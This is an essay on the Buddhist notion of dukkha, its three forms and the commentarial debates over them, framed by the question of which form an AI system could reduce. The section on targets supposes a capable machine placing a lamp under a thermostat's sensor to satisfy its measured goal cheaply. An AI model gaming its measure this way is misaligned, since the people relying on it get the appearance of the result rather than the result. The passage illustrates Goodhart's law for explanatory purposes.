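# The three forms of dukkha and which of them an AI system could reduce

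## What does dukkha mean, and what would it be for a machine to reduce it?

Dukkha is the Pali word for the problem that Buddhist practice aims to solve. Pali is the language of the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism, the main tradition of Sri Lanka and much of mainland Southeast Asia. The Sanskrit form of the word is *duhkha*. English translators usually write "suffering", but dukkha covers more than pain. Buddhist texts apply the word to sickness, grief, growing old, pleasures that end, and, in some passages, everything an ordinary person experiences.

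Dukkha, the Buddhist term often translated as "suffering", covers three things: painful feeling, the unsatisfactoriness of pleasure that ends, and the unsatisfactoriness of whatever depends on causes and passes away. Some writers hold that artificial intelligence should reduce suffering, and a few of them take this aim from Buddhism. A machine could reduce one form of dukkha without affecting the other two.

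### The trouble with "suffering"

*Dukkha* is the opposite of *sukha*. According to Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, the prefix *su-* means good or easy and *du-* means bad or difficult, so at the most basic level sukha is the pleasant and dukkha the unpleasant. Two proposed etymologies suggest discomfort or unsteadiness more than agony. A popular one holds that *kha* was once the axle hole of a wheel, which makes dukkha the bumpy ride of a cart whose axle fits badly. Some philologists instead prefer a derivation from Sanskrit words for "standing badly", hence unsteady.

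According to Lion's Roar's *What is Dukkha?*, few people would describe their lives as marked by suffering, so "suffering" is too drastic a translation of *dukkha* in a claim about every life.

In *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, an annotated translation of the Buddha's first sermon, Harvey makes a more exact objection based on grammar. As a noun, dukkha means pain, first of the body and then by extension of the mind. But in the sermon's line about birth, the word agrees in number and gender with "birth", which makes it an adjective. The line means that birth is *painful*, in that it brings obvious or subtle pain, not that birth is a kind of suffering or that birth suffers. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to reduce dukkha. Pain comes in amounts, but "painful" describes how something affects a person, and one can change that effect by altering either the thing or the way the person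 takes it.

The Secular Buddhist Network's *What's the problem?* (2022) warns that translating dukkha as "suffering" makes Buddhism seem to promise too much. Bodily pain, frustration and loss are normal parts of human life, and meditation can't prevent earthquakes or cancer, but practice can change how people respond to them. The essay uses a simile from the Pali scriptures in which an arrow hits a man, who then makes the wound worse by firing a second arrow at himself. The first arrow is the pain, and the second is the craving and hatred with which he responds to it. On this account, Buddhism deals only with the second arrow. Traditional Buddhists can accept the simile but reject this conclusion, because they hold that the path leads to a complete end of dukkha. The essayist thinks nobody has reached such an end. The dispute is therefore partly about what Buddhism can achieve, which a different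 translation of dukkha would not settle.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. "Unsatisfactoriness" is accurate but rather cold. The American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu uses "stress" in his translation, *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion*, which fits aging better than it fits a broken leg. *Dukkha*, a page on Access to Insight, an online library of Theravada texts, sensibly advises that each rendering has its merits in some context, and that a reader who believes he has found the best one should think again. "Suffering" remains the common choice, and it does little harm as long as readers remember that dukkha can include a pleasant afternoon.

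### The four noble truths

According to Buddhist tradition, the Buddha gave his first sermon seven weeks after his awakening, to five former companions in a deer park near Varanasi. He taught four truths: there is dukkha; it arises from craving for sensual pleasures, for existence or for non-existence; it ceases when craving ceases; and the way to end it is an eightfold path of right view, resolve, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration.

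Dhamma.gift's *Setting in Motion the Wheel of the Dhamma*, an online edition of the sermon, gives the listener a task for each truth, which is to understand suffering fully, abandon its origin, realize its cessation and develop the path. The origin to be abandoned is craving, and suffering ends when craving does. Anyone who proposes to attack suffering directly is therefore taking a different approach from the Buddha's, though this doesn't prove that the attempt must fail.

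Harvey thinks the tasks are even a reason to avoid the familiar phrase "noble truth", because the thing to abandon is craving, not a truth about craving. He prefers "true realities for the spiritually ennobled ones", meaning people who have had direct insight into them. The other translator agrees that craving should be abandoned, but replies fairly in the notes to *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion* that in Vedic Sanskrit, as in everyday English, a "truth" can be a fact as well as a statement about it.

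The Buddha names eight things as dukkha in the first truth. The first four are birth, aging, illness and death, which happen to every body. The next three are union with what is displeasing, separation from what is pleasing, and not getting what one wants, which depend on someone's likes and wishes. The eighth is the strange one: "in brief, the five aggregates subject to clinging".

The five aggregates are the components into which Buddhist texts analyse a person: body, feeling, recognition, mental formations (such as intentions and habits) and consciousness. They are "subject to clinging" because people seize on them as "I" and "mine". The list starts with events that anyone would call hard and ends with the whole make-up of a person, and the words "in brief" show that this last item sums up the other seven. In a short discourse from the same collection, Dhamma.gift's *Aggregates*, the Buddha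 leaves out the seven and defines the first truth by the aggregates alone.

Harvey points out a pun in the phrase, since *upadana*, the Pali word for clinging, also means fuel. He translates the phrase as "bundles of grasping-fuel". Clinging feeds on the aggregates as fire feeds on wood, and clinging itself is only a part of one aggregate, the mental formations. Interpreters disagree about whether the aggregates would still count as dukkha once clinging had ended.

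The count of eight depends on the edition of the Pali text. Dhamma.gift's translation follows two Asian editions. A European edition adds sorrow, lamentation, pain, unhappiness and distress, as other scriptural definitions of the first truth do. Harvey's version includes these, and Thanissaro's includes them but leaves out illness. Every version ends with the aggregates, so the different counts don't change the substance of the definition.

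### From seeing an apple to clinging to it

*Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics* (Harris 2014) uses the example of an apple to explain the Buddhist account of how craving begins.

When someone with working eyes looks at an apple, visual awareness arises. The meeting of object, sense organ and awareness is called *contact*, which here is just seeing something red and round.

Next comes *feeling*, which in Buddhist usage means only whether an experience is pleasant, painful or neutral. It is distinct from emotion. According to Tricycle, love and hate are dispositions towards things, whereas feeling is the pleasure or pain of meeting them. The sight of the apple is pleasant, and an impulse to reach out and taste it comes with the pleasure.

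The error begins with *ignorance*, which here means taking what is impermanent, without self and unsatisfactory to be permanent, independent and satisfying. A botanist has this ignorance as much as anyone, because it is not a lack of information. On the Buddhist view, a person actually experiences a stream of momentary impressions, such as a colour, a smell, a touch or a sweetness. An ordinary mind turns these into one lasting object, the apple, and adds one lasting self that owns it.

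That mistake leads to *craving*, a thirst for the apple and for the pleasure to continue. Craving then becomes *clinging*, in which the person actively goes after what he wants. If somebody else takes the apple first, he feels resentful or envious. Much ordinary misery occurs at this last step.

An awakened person (*arahant*), someone in whom ignorance and craving have ended for good, sees and tastes the same apple with the same senses. He even calls it an apple, but he uses the name as people use "forest" for a group of trees, without supposing that there is another object besides the trees. He enjoys the taste, but no craving follows. He can also feel pain. Harris cites scriptures in which the Buddha falls ill and has a splinter in his toe. Buddhist sources disagree about whether an awakened person feels mental pain. Either way, awakening breaks the chain between feeling and craving but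 leaves contact and feeling working.

Nirvana (Pali *nibbana*) is the state reached through awakening. Harvey's glossary defines it as the destruction of attachment, hatred and delusion, the cessation of pain, and the unconditioned state, which does not depend on causes. Reaching it also ends rebirth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* explains that most Buddhists in history have literally believed that beings are reborn again and again in hells, heavens, and animal and human worlds, and that awakening frees them from this cycle. In Theravada teaching, the awakened person enters nirvana at death and is not reborn. Some modern teachers interpret the realms of rebirth as states of mind within a single life, which makes the goal more modest and easier for an outsider to assess.

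Craving, one link in the chain, is harder to identify than the example suggests. Harvey insists that craving is "demanding desire" and that other desires, such as the desire to do something, can be wholesome and belong to the path. The Secular Buddhist Network essayist objects that if the only difference is that craving blocks awakening, people who have never met an awakened person cannot use it to tell the two apart. He compares them to someone who steps out of a front door in Wales and asks whether to turn left or right for Australia. He suggests that craving feeds on itself, with each round of wanting adding to the pressure for the next, whereas wanting a glass of water is just a response to what the body needs. An observer might at least be able to look for that escalation.

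### Three tests for a target

Suppose that an engineer wants to build a machine that lowers some quantity. The quantity can serve as the machine's target only if it passes three tests:

1. There is a sign of it that the machine can observe.
2. There is a cause of it that the machine can change.
3. There is a way to check that the thing itself has fallen, and not only the sign.

A household thermostat in winter passes all of these tests. Its target is the gap between the room's temperature and the twenty degrees the owner has chosen. The sign is the reading of a sensor on the wall, and the cause it can change is the heat from the boiler. To check the result, the owner can put a second thermometer across the room, or sit there and notice whether she is cold.

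The third test is needed because a thermostat's sensor can show the target temperature while the room is cold. If someone stands a lamp under the sensor, the reading climbs to twenty, the boiler shuts off, and the room goes cold. A thermostat cannot move the lamp, but a more capable machine instructed to close the gap shown by the sensor might put a lamp there itself, since that is much cheaper than burning gas all evening. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

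Something can also pass one of the first two tests and fail the other. A barometer gives a good sign of a coming storm, but its owner can do nothing about the storm. Opening a window clears a room of an odourless gas, but a householder without a detector won't know when to open it.

After an operation, a nurse asks a patient to rate her pain from zero to ten. She answers seven, the nurse gives her morphine, and half an hour later she answers three. The number is the sign, and the nurse can change the cause because morphine damps the signals that produce the pain. But the result is harder to check than a thermostat's. The patient's number may have fallen because her pain has fallen, or because she is too drowsy to care about the question, wants to go home, or does not want another injection. Nobody can measure her pain separately from her report, as they could check a thermostat's reading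 with a second thermometer.

The nurse can still check whether the patient coughs without wincing, sleeps, walks to the bathroom and stops asking for more of the drug. Each of these signs can mislead, but for different reasons. Drowsiness will produce a low pain score and a quiet patient, but it won't make the patient get up and walk. When signs with different weaknesses all point to less pain, it is reasonable to believe that the pain has gone down. Felt pain therefore passes the third test less clearly than room temperature does, but well enough for hospitals to base treatment on it.

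The score measures only painful feeling. One patient who answers zero may be at ease, while another may badly want the morphine never to wear off. In the terms of the apple example, the second patient has both pleasant feeling and craving, yet her score is the same. A machine meant to reduce craving would need some other sign, and its builders would first have to say how her wish for more morphine differs from a wish for a glass of water.

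## What are the three forms, and how do Buddhist texts tell them apart?

A patient who rates her pain at zero but dreads the morphine wearing off has no painful feeling to report. Buddhist commentators would still say she has dukkha, because they count painful feeling as only one of its three forms. Her relief is pleasant but will end, so it counts as the suffering of change. It also depends on a drug, a nerve and a nurse, and whatever depends on causes and passes away counts as conditioned suffering.

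The Pali discourses that list the three forms do not define them. The definitions come from commentators who lived centuries later and who disagree about how far conditioned suffering extends.

### Two short discourses

Two discourses in the *Samyutta Nikaya* ("Connected Discourses", SN) list the three forms. In SN 38.14, a wanderer named Jambukhadaka asks Sariputta, one of the Buddha's leading disciples, what people mean when they talk about suffering. In Dhamma.gift's *SN38:14 Suffering*, Sariputta answers that there are three kinds: suffering due to pain, due to formations and due to change. Jambukhadaka then asks whether there is a way to understand them fully, without asking what each one is, and Sariputta recites the eightfold path.

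In SN 45.165, the Buddha gives his monks the same three names in the same order. He tells them to cultivate the path for the "full comprehension, clear understanding, ending and abandonment" of all three forms, in Walshe's translation, *Dukkhata Sutta*. Sariputta had spoken only of understanding them. The Buddha's words imply that even conditioned suffering can end, though he does not say whether it ends during life or at death.

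These discourses offer little explanation of the three forms beyond their names, which in Pali are *dukkha-dukkhata*, *sankhara-dukkhata* and *viparinama-dukkhata*. Walshe explains *dukkhata* as an abstract noun for suffering in the most general sense, so *dukkha-dukkhata* uses the same root twice, once for ordinary pain and once for the wider idea. The translation *Stress* avoids the repetition by using two different words in "the stressfulness of pain", and translates the other two forms as the stressfulness "of fabrication" and "of change".

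"Fabrication" and "formations" both translate *sankhara*, the hardest of the words. According to Harris, it literally means what has come about through several causes together. The same word names one of the five aggregates, the mental formations, but Walshe takes it here in its broadest sense, as any conditioned phenomenon, which includes a toothache or a table as well as an intention.

Modern accounts, including Harris's, usually list the suffering of change before conditioned suffering, so that the forms run from the obvious to the subtle. The two discourses list pain first, then conditioned suffering (the suffering of formations), then change. Neither discourse ranks conditioned suffering as the deepest form, and that ranking seems to come from the commentators.

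### How the commentators defined them

Modern translators usually explain the two discourses with definitions from Buddhaghosa, who compiled the *Visuddhimagga* ("Path of Purification"), a Theravada meditation manual, around the fifth century. Dhamma.gift's *SN45:165 Suffering* summarizes them in a note:

- Painful suffering is painful feeling, bodily or mental.
- The suffering of change is pleasant feeling, which brings suffering when it comes to an end.
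- Conditioned suffering covers everything in the "three planes" that depends on causes, since all of it is "oppressed by rise and fall".

The three planes are the regions in which beings are reborn: the sense sphere (where humans and animals live), a higher sphere of fine matter, and a sphere without matter. Two of Buddhaghosa's definitions each describe a kind of feeling, but his definition of conditioned suffering covers almost everything in the world. A pebble meets this definition because it arises from causes and wears away, though no one thinks it feels pain.

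Buddhaghosa's explanation of the word *dukkha* makes this less strange. He derives it from *du*, "vile", and *kha*, "empty", in a chapter that Ñāṇamoli and khantibalo present in Pali with English and Russian translations (*Описание способностей и реальностей*). This derivation competes with the axle hole and the bad footing as etymology, but it is more useful as a guide to his thinking. He calls the things covered by the first truth empty because they lack the lastingness, beauty, pleasure and self that foolish people imagine in them, and even a pebble, which feels nothing, can lack lastingness.

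Buddhaghosa also quotes an older list in which suffering has four meanings: oppressing, being formed, burning and changing. "Being formed" and "changing" have clear counterparts among the three forms, but "oppressing" and "burning" do not. The four meanings are also aspects of a single truth, so one toothache could show all four.

Vasubandhu, an Indian philosopher of the fourth to fifth century, wrote the *Treasury of the Abhidharma*. Abhidharma is the branch of Buddhist scholarship that analyses experience into its elements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu*, the book's verses summarize the doctrines of a school in Kashmir, and Vasubandhu often disagrees with them in his own prose commentary. Harris reports that in the commentary Vasubandhu grants that a pleasant feeling is agreeable when it arises and while it lasts, and that only its change is suffering.

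Vasubandhu also applies the forms to more than feelings. If a wasp stings someone, the pain is painful suffering in the strict sense, and the wasp and the victim's awareness of the pain are painful suffering by extension. In the same way, the suffering of change includes the things people enjoy and their awareness of them.

Asanga, by tradition Vasubandhu's elder half-brother, focuses on the mind in which a feeling occurs. Harris quotes his description of conditioned suffering as "accompanied by a state of indisposition". He means that harmful habits and dormant tendencies remain in the mind, ready to ripen into anger, craving or jealousy. Suppose a man who has resented his brother for years is on a train, looking at fields and feeling nothing in particular. A message from his brother appears on his phone, and he is angry before he has read it. He felt no pain while looking at the fields,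 but the resentment was already in his mind.

Asanga adds that in such a condition "one's welfare is not secure". He connects this with the doctrine of subtle impermanence, that things disintegrate as soon as they come into existence rather than only wearing out in the end. Harris explains that only people in advanced states of meditation can observe this directly. Everyone else has to infer it from the fact that things change.

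The Tibetan commentator Tsongkhapa (1357–1419) combines insecurity with habit in his account of conditioned suffering. In a passage that Harris quotes, he grants that people have moments without painful feeling, but says that countless sufferings are still on the verge of arising because their aggregates remain embedded in dysfunctional tendencies. He calls conditioned suffering the root of the other two forms and recommends meditating on it often.

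Buddhaghosa and Tsongkhapa would both say that the man on the train has conditioned suffering, but for different reasons. For Buddhaghosa, it is enough that the view, the seat and the feeling arise and pass away. Tsongkhapa would also point to the man's tendencies, which another person on the same train might not have.

### Which feeling goes with which form

Buddhist texts recognize three kinds of feeling and three forms of dukkha, and the commentators pair them off.

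| Form | Feeling paired with it | Reason for the pairing | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful suffering | Painful | The feeling itself hurts | By extension, causes of pain and the awareness of them |
| Suffering of change | Pleasant | Pain arises when the feeling ends | By extension, sources of pleasure and the awareness of them |
| Conditioned suffering | Neutral | No other form applies to neutral feeling | Painful and pleasant feeling, and other conditioned things |

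Conditioned suffering includes painful and pleasant feelings as well as neutral ones, since they all depend on causes and pass away, though its row may make it look limited to neutral feeling. A stubbed toe is both painful suffering and conditioned suffering, and a good meal is both the suffering of change and conditioned suffering. The feel of a sleeve on the arm, which is neither pleasant nor painful, is only conditioned suffering. Harris reports that Vasubandhu pairs neutral feeling with conditioned suffering because it is unsatisfactory in no other way.

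A tax office could do something similar. If every resident pays income tax, while shopkeepers also pay a business tax and landlords a property tax, the office might label its three files "business", "property" and "income only". Shopkeepers and landlords would still pay income tax, even though the labels on their files don't mention it.

The pairing of pleasant feeling with change has a basis in how Buddhist scholars define feeling. In one definition that Kramer reports, a pleasant feeling is one that a person wishes to have again once it has stopped, a painful feeling is one she wishes to be rid of, and a neutral feeling prompts neither wish. If pleasure by definition leaves people wanting it back, its ending is inherently a problem. This definition is a little hard to reconcile with the awakened person, who enjoys an apple without craving it. Either his pleasure involves a wish that isn't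 craving, or the definition describes only ordinary people.

In *Causes of the Three Kinds of Suffering*, an extract from his Chinese commentary on the Lotus Sutra, Tao-sheng treats the three feelings as causes of the three forms. Painful feeling goes against what a person wants and produces anger. Pleasant feeling follows what a person is used to and produces desire. Feeling that is neither pleasant nor painful produces stupidity. Anger, desire and stupidity lead people to act and speak badly, which causes further suffering in later lives.

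Tao-sheng gives neutral feeling a larger role than Vasubandhu's explanation does, because he treats it as the occasion for confusion, a specific fault of its own. Walshe's notes on SN 45.165 similarly connect the neutral feeling of conditioned suffering with the indifference of people who do not understand suffering. Both tie neutral feeling to ignorance, but the pairing can't establish whether that is enough to make a neutral moment *suffering*.

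### Where the eight sufferings belong

The Buddha's first sermon lists eight things as dukkha, from birth to the five aggregates, but does not sort them into three forms. Harris reports that Asanga classes the aggregates subject to clinging as conditioned suffering, and separation from what is pleasing and not getting what one wants as the suffering of change. The remaining five (birth, aging, illness, death and union with what is displeasing) fit most naturally under painful suffering. Birth is a slightly mixed case, since Buddhaghosa counts it as suffering both because it hurts and because it is the foundation for later sufferings.

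The two items under the suffering of change are the debatable ones. Suppose a woman grieves because her closest friend moves abroad. Her grief fits the definition of painful suffering, which is based on how an experience feels, and Harris thinks that is the most natural place for it. Asanga classifies it by its cause instead, and puts it under the suffering of change because it comes from her attachment to something pleasant.

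Buddhist authors use the term "the suffering of change" inconsistently. When a pleasure ends and pain follows, some use it for the pain, although strictly that is painful suffering. Others use it for the pleasure, because it leads to pain. Anyone measuring how much of each form a person has needs to choose one usage to avoid counting the woman's grief twice.

The choice also affects what would count as a reduction. Suppose something dulled the woman's grief after her friend left. This would reduce the suffering of change if the term refers to the grief itself, but it might not if the term means that her pleasure in the friendship was liable to end in pain.

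### One pleasure, or the whole system

The suffering of change and conditioned suffering are hard to keep apart, because both rest on impermanence. A pleasure leads to pain because it doesn't last, and a conditioned thing is unsatisfactory because it arises and passes away. Harris admits that it is not immediately apparent why Buddhists need two terms. Conditioned suffering has a wider scope, but that alone does little to distinguish them, since the suffering of change might just be conditioned suffering as it applies to pleasure.

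Harris asks what is wrong with a pleasant feeling *because it is pleasant*, and then what could be wrong with a neutral one. The problem with a pleasant feeling is the loss of that particular pleasure. Someone who loves her fortnight by the sea, for example, is miserable on the way home. A neutral feeling can't be unsatisfactory in this way, because she won't miss it. If something is wrong with it, the fault must lie in its surroundings.

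He therefore calls the suffering of change "atomic" and conditioned suffering "holistic". The suffering of change is a drawback of a single pleasure. Conditioned suffering belongs to every experience, whether pleasant, painful or neutral, because the experience occurs in a mind that works under ignorance and craving. The mind produces the experience, which then helps keep the mind working that way. For example, a dull afternoon contributes to the next day's irritation even if nothing unpleasant happened.

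The two forms also go with different kinds of fear. A person who fears the end of a holiday or the loss of a house can name what she is afraid of losing. The unease that Harris associates with conditioned suffering has no such object. He compares it to anxiety in roughly the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's sense, an unease about the conditions of one's existence as a whole.

Harris illustrates all three forms with arguments that someone might use to persuade a friend to leave an abusive partner. She could remind her friend how terrible particular incidents were, which appeals to painful suffering. If the friend replies that there are happy times too, she could answer that these are only respites before the abuse returns, which corresponds to the suffering of change. The friend could still insist that the happy and peaceful times together outweigh the bad. The remaining argument is that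 the friend can't really enjoy the good times, because she is always anxious about when the violence will start again. This corresponds to conditioned suffering, and it is an objection to treating the moments as separate and adding them up.

The example shows the difference in scope clearly, but it fits neutral experience less well. Unlike the man looking out of the train window, the friend is anxious and would probably say so if asked. Walshe's description of neutral feeling as the indifference of people who have not noticed their situation fits the man much better than the anxiety Harris describes.

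A passage Harris quotes from the scholar Engle suggests a way to reconcile the two. Engle writes that reflecting on radical impermanence creates "a profound sense of helplessness", and that this feeling is a *realization* of conditioned suffering. On this view, the anxiety comes from noticing a condition that was already there. Conditioned suffering itself need not feel like anything, so a person who reports no unease may have just as much of it as someone who is anxious.

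Harris reconstructs his contrast from several authors. It suits Asanga and Tsongkhapa, who both write about a mind full of harmful tendencies, better than it suits Buddhaghosa. Buddhaghosa's phrase "oppressed by rise and fall" does not mention a mind and could apply to a pebble, which is not part of a cognitive system.

### The wide reading and the narrow reading

When an awakened person enjoys an apple without craving more, is the taste conditioned suffering? The taste depends on the fruit and a working tongue, and it is gone in a few seconds.

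It is conditioned suffering on the wide reading, which applies the term to every conditioned thing in the cycle of rebirth because all such things arise and pass away. The narrow reading limits the term to experience in a mind subject to ignorance and craving. This man has neither, so on that reading it is not conditioned suffering.

Buddhaghosa's definition supports the wide reading most clearly. He backs it with a line from the scriptures, "What is impermanent is painful", which applies regardless of anyone's state of mind. *Scriptural Definitions* similarly gives four reasons for calling something dukkha: it is under constant pressure from arising and dissolution, it cannot stay in its original state, it is a basis for affliction, and it is opposed to happiness. All formations are under the pressure of arising and dissolution, but happiness exists only as a feeling, so the awakened man's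 enjoyment would not stop the apple or its taste from being dukkha.

The first sermon supports the narrow reading. In it, the Buddha sums up suffering as the five aggregates *subject to clinging*, which Harris takes to mean any aggregate that arises in a being under the influence of craving and ignorance. Asanga identifies this item with conditioned suffering, so the same restriction applies to conditioned suffering. Harris concludes that liberated beings experience neither the suffering of change nor conditioned suffering. They can still feel pain, as the Buddha did from his splinter.

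The sermon's phrase is less decisive than it looks. A note in Ñāṇamoli's *Visuddhimagga* (1956) quotes a later commentary on Buddhaghosa, according to which the aggregates are "the result of past clinging" and some of this result remains until an awakened person's last moment of consciousness. The aggregates might then count as "subject to clinging" because clinging once produced them, even though the awakened person no longer clings to anything. In terms of Harvey's pun on clinging and fuel, they would be like a log that is still firewood after the fire has gone out.

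The two readings therefore differ on what awakening achieves during life. On the wide reading, the awakened man has stopped craving and will not be reborn, but his body and feelings remain conditioned suffering until he dies. On the narrow reading, this form of dukkha has already ended, and he is left only with physical pain, such as a sore toe.

The wide and narrow readings also differ over whether conditioned suffering comes in degrees. Under the wide reading, a peaceful life contains as much of it as a wretched one, since both consist entirely of things that arise and pass away. Under the narrow reading, it could lessen as ignorance and craving weaken. For modern Buddhists who do not believe in rebirth, the wide reading also has the awkward implication that death ends everyone's conditioned suffering, whether or not they practised, because it ends everyone's aggregates.

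Vasubandhu's verses do not fit either reading neatly. In Pruden's translation of the *Abhidharmakośa*, he calls conditioned things other than the path "impure" because defilements such as craving adhere to them. A few verses later, he calls these impure things suffering. A conditioned thing therefore counts as suffering only if defilements adhere to it, which sounds like the narrow reading.

But he applies the test to whole classes of things. He classes eyes, ears and other material organs as always impure, with no exception for an awakened person's. In another verse, reproduced by Wisdom Library, he adds that the two painful feelings, bodily and mental, are always impure, while nine other faculties can be either pure or impure. Pleasant and neutral feeling must be among those nine, because they are still on the standard list of twenty-two faculties after the items he has already classified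 are removed. Read literally, the verses imply that a living awakened person's body counts as suffering but some of that person's pleasures don't.

### Is the path itself suffering?

The eightfold path is conditioned, since a meditator's concentration, for example, has causes and eventually stops. If everything conditioned is suffering, then the path is suffering too, and Buddhists who practice it are cultivating suffering in order to end it.

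Buddhaghosa accepts the premise, writing in Ñāṇamoli's translation that the states belonging to the path and its results are suffering due to formations, because they are impermanent. But he denies that they belong to the noble *truth* of suffering, the suffering that people take up the Buddhist life to understand. He thus uses the word "suffering" both for any impermanent state and, more narrowly, for the aggregates as objects of clinging, excluding craving, which he assigns to the truth of the origin.

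Here Buddhaghosa uses "conditioned suffering" more broadly than the translators' notes define it. The notes restrict it to the three planes of rebirth. He places the highest states of the path on a fourth plane, the "supramundane", but still counts them as conditioned suffering because they don't last. Elsewhere he compares suffering to a disease and the path to its medicine. In his broader use of the word, the path is also suffering, though nobody needs to be cured of it.

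Vasubandhu doesn't need the double meaning, because he excludes the path from the impure things at the start. The path is then conditioned without being suffering, which makes "conditioned suffering" a slightly misleading name.

Neither solution covers everything a Buddhist might call practice. Buddhaghosa distinguishes "mundane" knowledge of the truths, which people get from hearsay, from direct insight, which he calls supramundane. The path in his argument is the path of direct insight, and a beginner who meditates after reading a book has not reached it. Her mind is still subject to ignorance and craving, so an hour of calm meditation is conditioned suffering even on the narrow reading, even if it does her a lot of good.

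## Why would pleasant and neutral experience count as suffering?

A beginner who has just meditated calmly for an hour would say she felt fine, so calling that hour suffering requires an argument. Buddhist texts give several, the shortest of which relies on impermanence alone. Others rely on what craving does to pleasure, and some Buddhists even denied that pleasure exists.

### From impermanence to suffering

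In the *Rahogata Sutta* (SN 36.11), as translated on Access to Insight, a monk asks the Buddha about two of his statements. The Buddha has said that there are three feelings, pleasant, painful and neutral, but also that "whatever is felt is within suffering". If all three belong to suffering, it is hard to see why he distinguishes them. The Buddha praises the question and replies that in the second statement he was referring to the impermanence of conditioned phenomena, which fade, cease and change.

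He does not claim that pleasant feelings secretly hurt. His reasoning seems to be this:

1. Every feeling is impermanent.
2. Whatever is impermanent is suffering.
3. Therefore every feeling is suffering.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would dispute the first. The second is the scriptural line that Buddhaghosa quotes to support the wide reading, and in *Saṁyutta Nikāya 35* the Buddha applies it to the eye, the ear and the mind. But it isn't obviously true, because impermanence can be welcome, as it is with a toothache.

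The traditional commentary on SN 36.11 defends the premise by equating impermanence with death and adding that no suffering is worse than death. In a note to Dhamma.gift's *Alone*, another version of the discourse, the annotator calls this explanation "not very cogent", and he is right, since a feeling can end without anyone dying. He argues instead that an impermanent feeling cannot provide stable happiness and security. That is true, but it is a fault in the feeling only if someone wants stable happiness from it.

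The argument therefore needs a premise about what people want. A passage from the book *Basic Buddhist Concepts*, quoted in 500 Yojanas' *Pleasures and Pain*, supplies one. It begins "Impermanence is not itself suffering" and explains that people suffer because they want constancy from a world that cannot offer it. With that addition, the argument becomes:

1. Every feeling is impermanent.
2. Ordinary people look to their feelings for lasting satisfaction.
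3. Nobody can get lasting satisfaction from something impermanent.
4. Therefore feelings are unsatisfactory for ordinary people.

The second premise is the doubtful one here, since hardly anyone expects a bag of crisps to satisfy them for ever. The Buddhist reply is that people's reactions show what they were counting on, whatever they would say if asked. In a discourse translated in Pali Study Group's *The tribulations of unreflective living*, the Buddha describes someone who is elated by gain, fame and praise and dejected by loss, disrepute and blame, because he does not reflect that all of these are impermanent. This description fits careers and reputations well but crisps less well, so the argument is stronger for some pleasures than for others.

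The revised argument also has a narrower conclusion. It does not show that an awakened person's feelings are suffering, because he does not look to them for lasting satisfaction. This favours the narrow reading of conditioned suffering. However, the Buddha mentions neither craving nor ordinary people when he explains his statement to the monk, which gives some support to the wide reading.

In another discourse, on Dhamma.gift, the Buddha tells a monk named Kotthika that any feeling arising from eye contact, whether pleasant, painful or neutral, is suffering, and that "you should give up desire for it". Here, calling a feeling "suffering" gives a reason not to want it. In that sense, even an awakened person's enjoyment of an apple could count as suffering, because it isn't worth craving. Pleasant and neutral experience can then still count as suffering, but the word no longer refers to anything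 bad happening to that person.

### Pleasures that people lose, guard and fight over

Harris divides the Buddhist complaints about pleasure into two kinds. *Object-related* faults come from the things people enjoy, which are fragile and hard to get. *Subject-related* faults come from the mind that enjoys them, and would remain even if the things lasted forever.

He illustrates object-related faults with a scene from the *Life of the Buddha* by the second-century poet Aśvaghoṣa. The future Buddha, still a prince, has just realized that everything passes. His father sends courtesans to tempt him back to royal life. The prince answers that he does not despise such pleasures and would enjoy them if old age, disease and death did not exist.

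Other texts add the hardship of getting and keeping things. People put up with heat, cold and insect bites to become rich, and then they quarrel over the money. Bhaddiya, a king who had become a monk, kept exclaiming "what bliss" while he meditated. The other monks assumed he was daydreaming about his palace. He explained to the Buddha that as a king he had been afraid all the time, despite his guards, and that his mind was only now at ease.

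These stories support the argument that people would do better to give up pleasure. The objects of pleasure are hard to get and do not last, and an ordinary person craves for the pleasure to continue, so it brings effort, fear and eventually grief.

Most of this is common experience, though some pleasures, such as watching a sunset, don't need guarding. The last step is the weak one, because a pleasure that ends is still good while it lasts. The philosopher Bill Vallicella raises the general worry in *Buddhism, Suffering, and One Reason I am not a Buddhist* that life routinely offers intense pleasures and deep satisfactions as well as pain and disappointment. The prince in the poem does not deny this, and neither does Vasubandhu, who grants that a pleasant feeling is agreeable until it changes. But once they grant it, the question becomes whether the pleasure outweighs the suffering, as it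 does for a woman who is miserable for one evening after two happy weeks by the sea.

A Buddhist can reply that the holiday causes more suffering than that one evening. *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts* (Framarin and Harris, 2021) explains that many Buddhist passages object to pleasure because it stimulates craving, which leads to further rebirth and suffering. If two weeks by the sea strengthen a craving that lasts many lifetimes, they might do far more harm than good. How convincing this reply is depends on whether one believes in rebirth. Someone who doesn't can still ask whether the holiday has made the woman harder to please in February, but the answer will vary from person to person.

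The reply also changes the subject from the fragility of seaside holidays to their effect on the mind of the person who takes them.

### The leper and the charcoal pit

Later in the same poem, though, Aśvaghoṣa's Buddha says that pleasures satisfy a man full of desires no more than firewood satisfies a fire in the wind. Harris concludes that a roomful of women whose beauty never faded would be the worst possible torment for such a man, because he would never stop wanting. Other Buddhist images illustrate the same point, such as a starving dog gnawing a bare bone smeared with blood.

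One of these images comes from a discourse to a wanderer named Magandiya, number 75 in the *Majjhima Nikaya* ("Middle-Length Discourses", MN). A leper with sores all over his limbs scratches off the scabs and burns his body over a pit of hot charcoal. This gives him "a certain measure of satisfaction and enjoyment", but it also makes the sores fouler and more infected. The Buddha compares him to people who crave sensual pleasures, because indulging their craving makes it stronger.

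The Buddha then supposes that a physician cures the leper. If two strong men dragged him back to the pit, he would struggle to get away, because the fire would hurt him. The Buddha asks whether the fire has only now become painful. Magandiya answers that it was painful before, but that the disease had damaged the man's senses, so he mistook the pain for pleasure.

Harris thinks the leper's pleasure is itself suffering, whatever it leads to, and that it is a misreading of the simile to treat the pleasure as good in itself but outweighed by the infection. The simile supports a slightly weaker claim. The leper's struggle at the pit shows that a healthy man doesn't want the fire, but a man who has eaten doesn't want more bread either, which doesn't show that the bread tasted bad when he was hungry. Magandiya's answer is plausible if it means that the fire was damaging the leper's flesh whether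 he felt it or not. It is much harder to accept as a claim about how the fire felt, because a burn that someone enjoys is not hurting him at that moment, however much harm it does.

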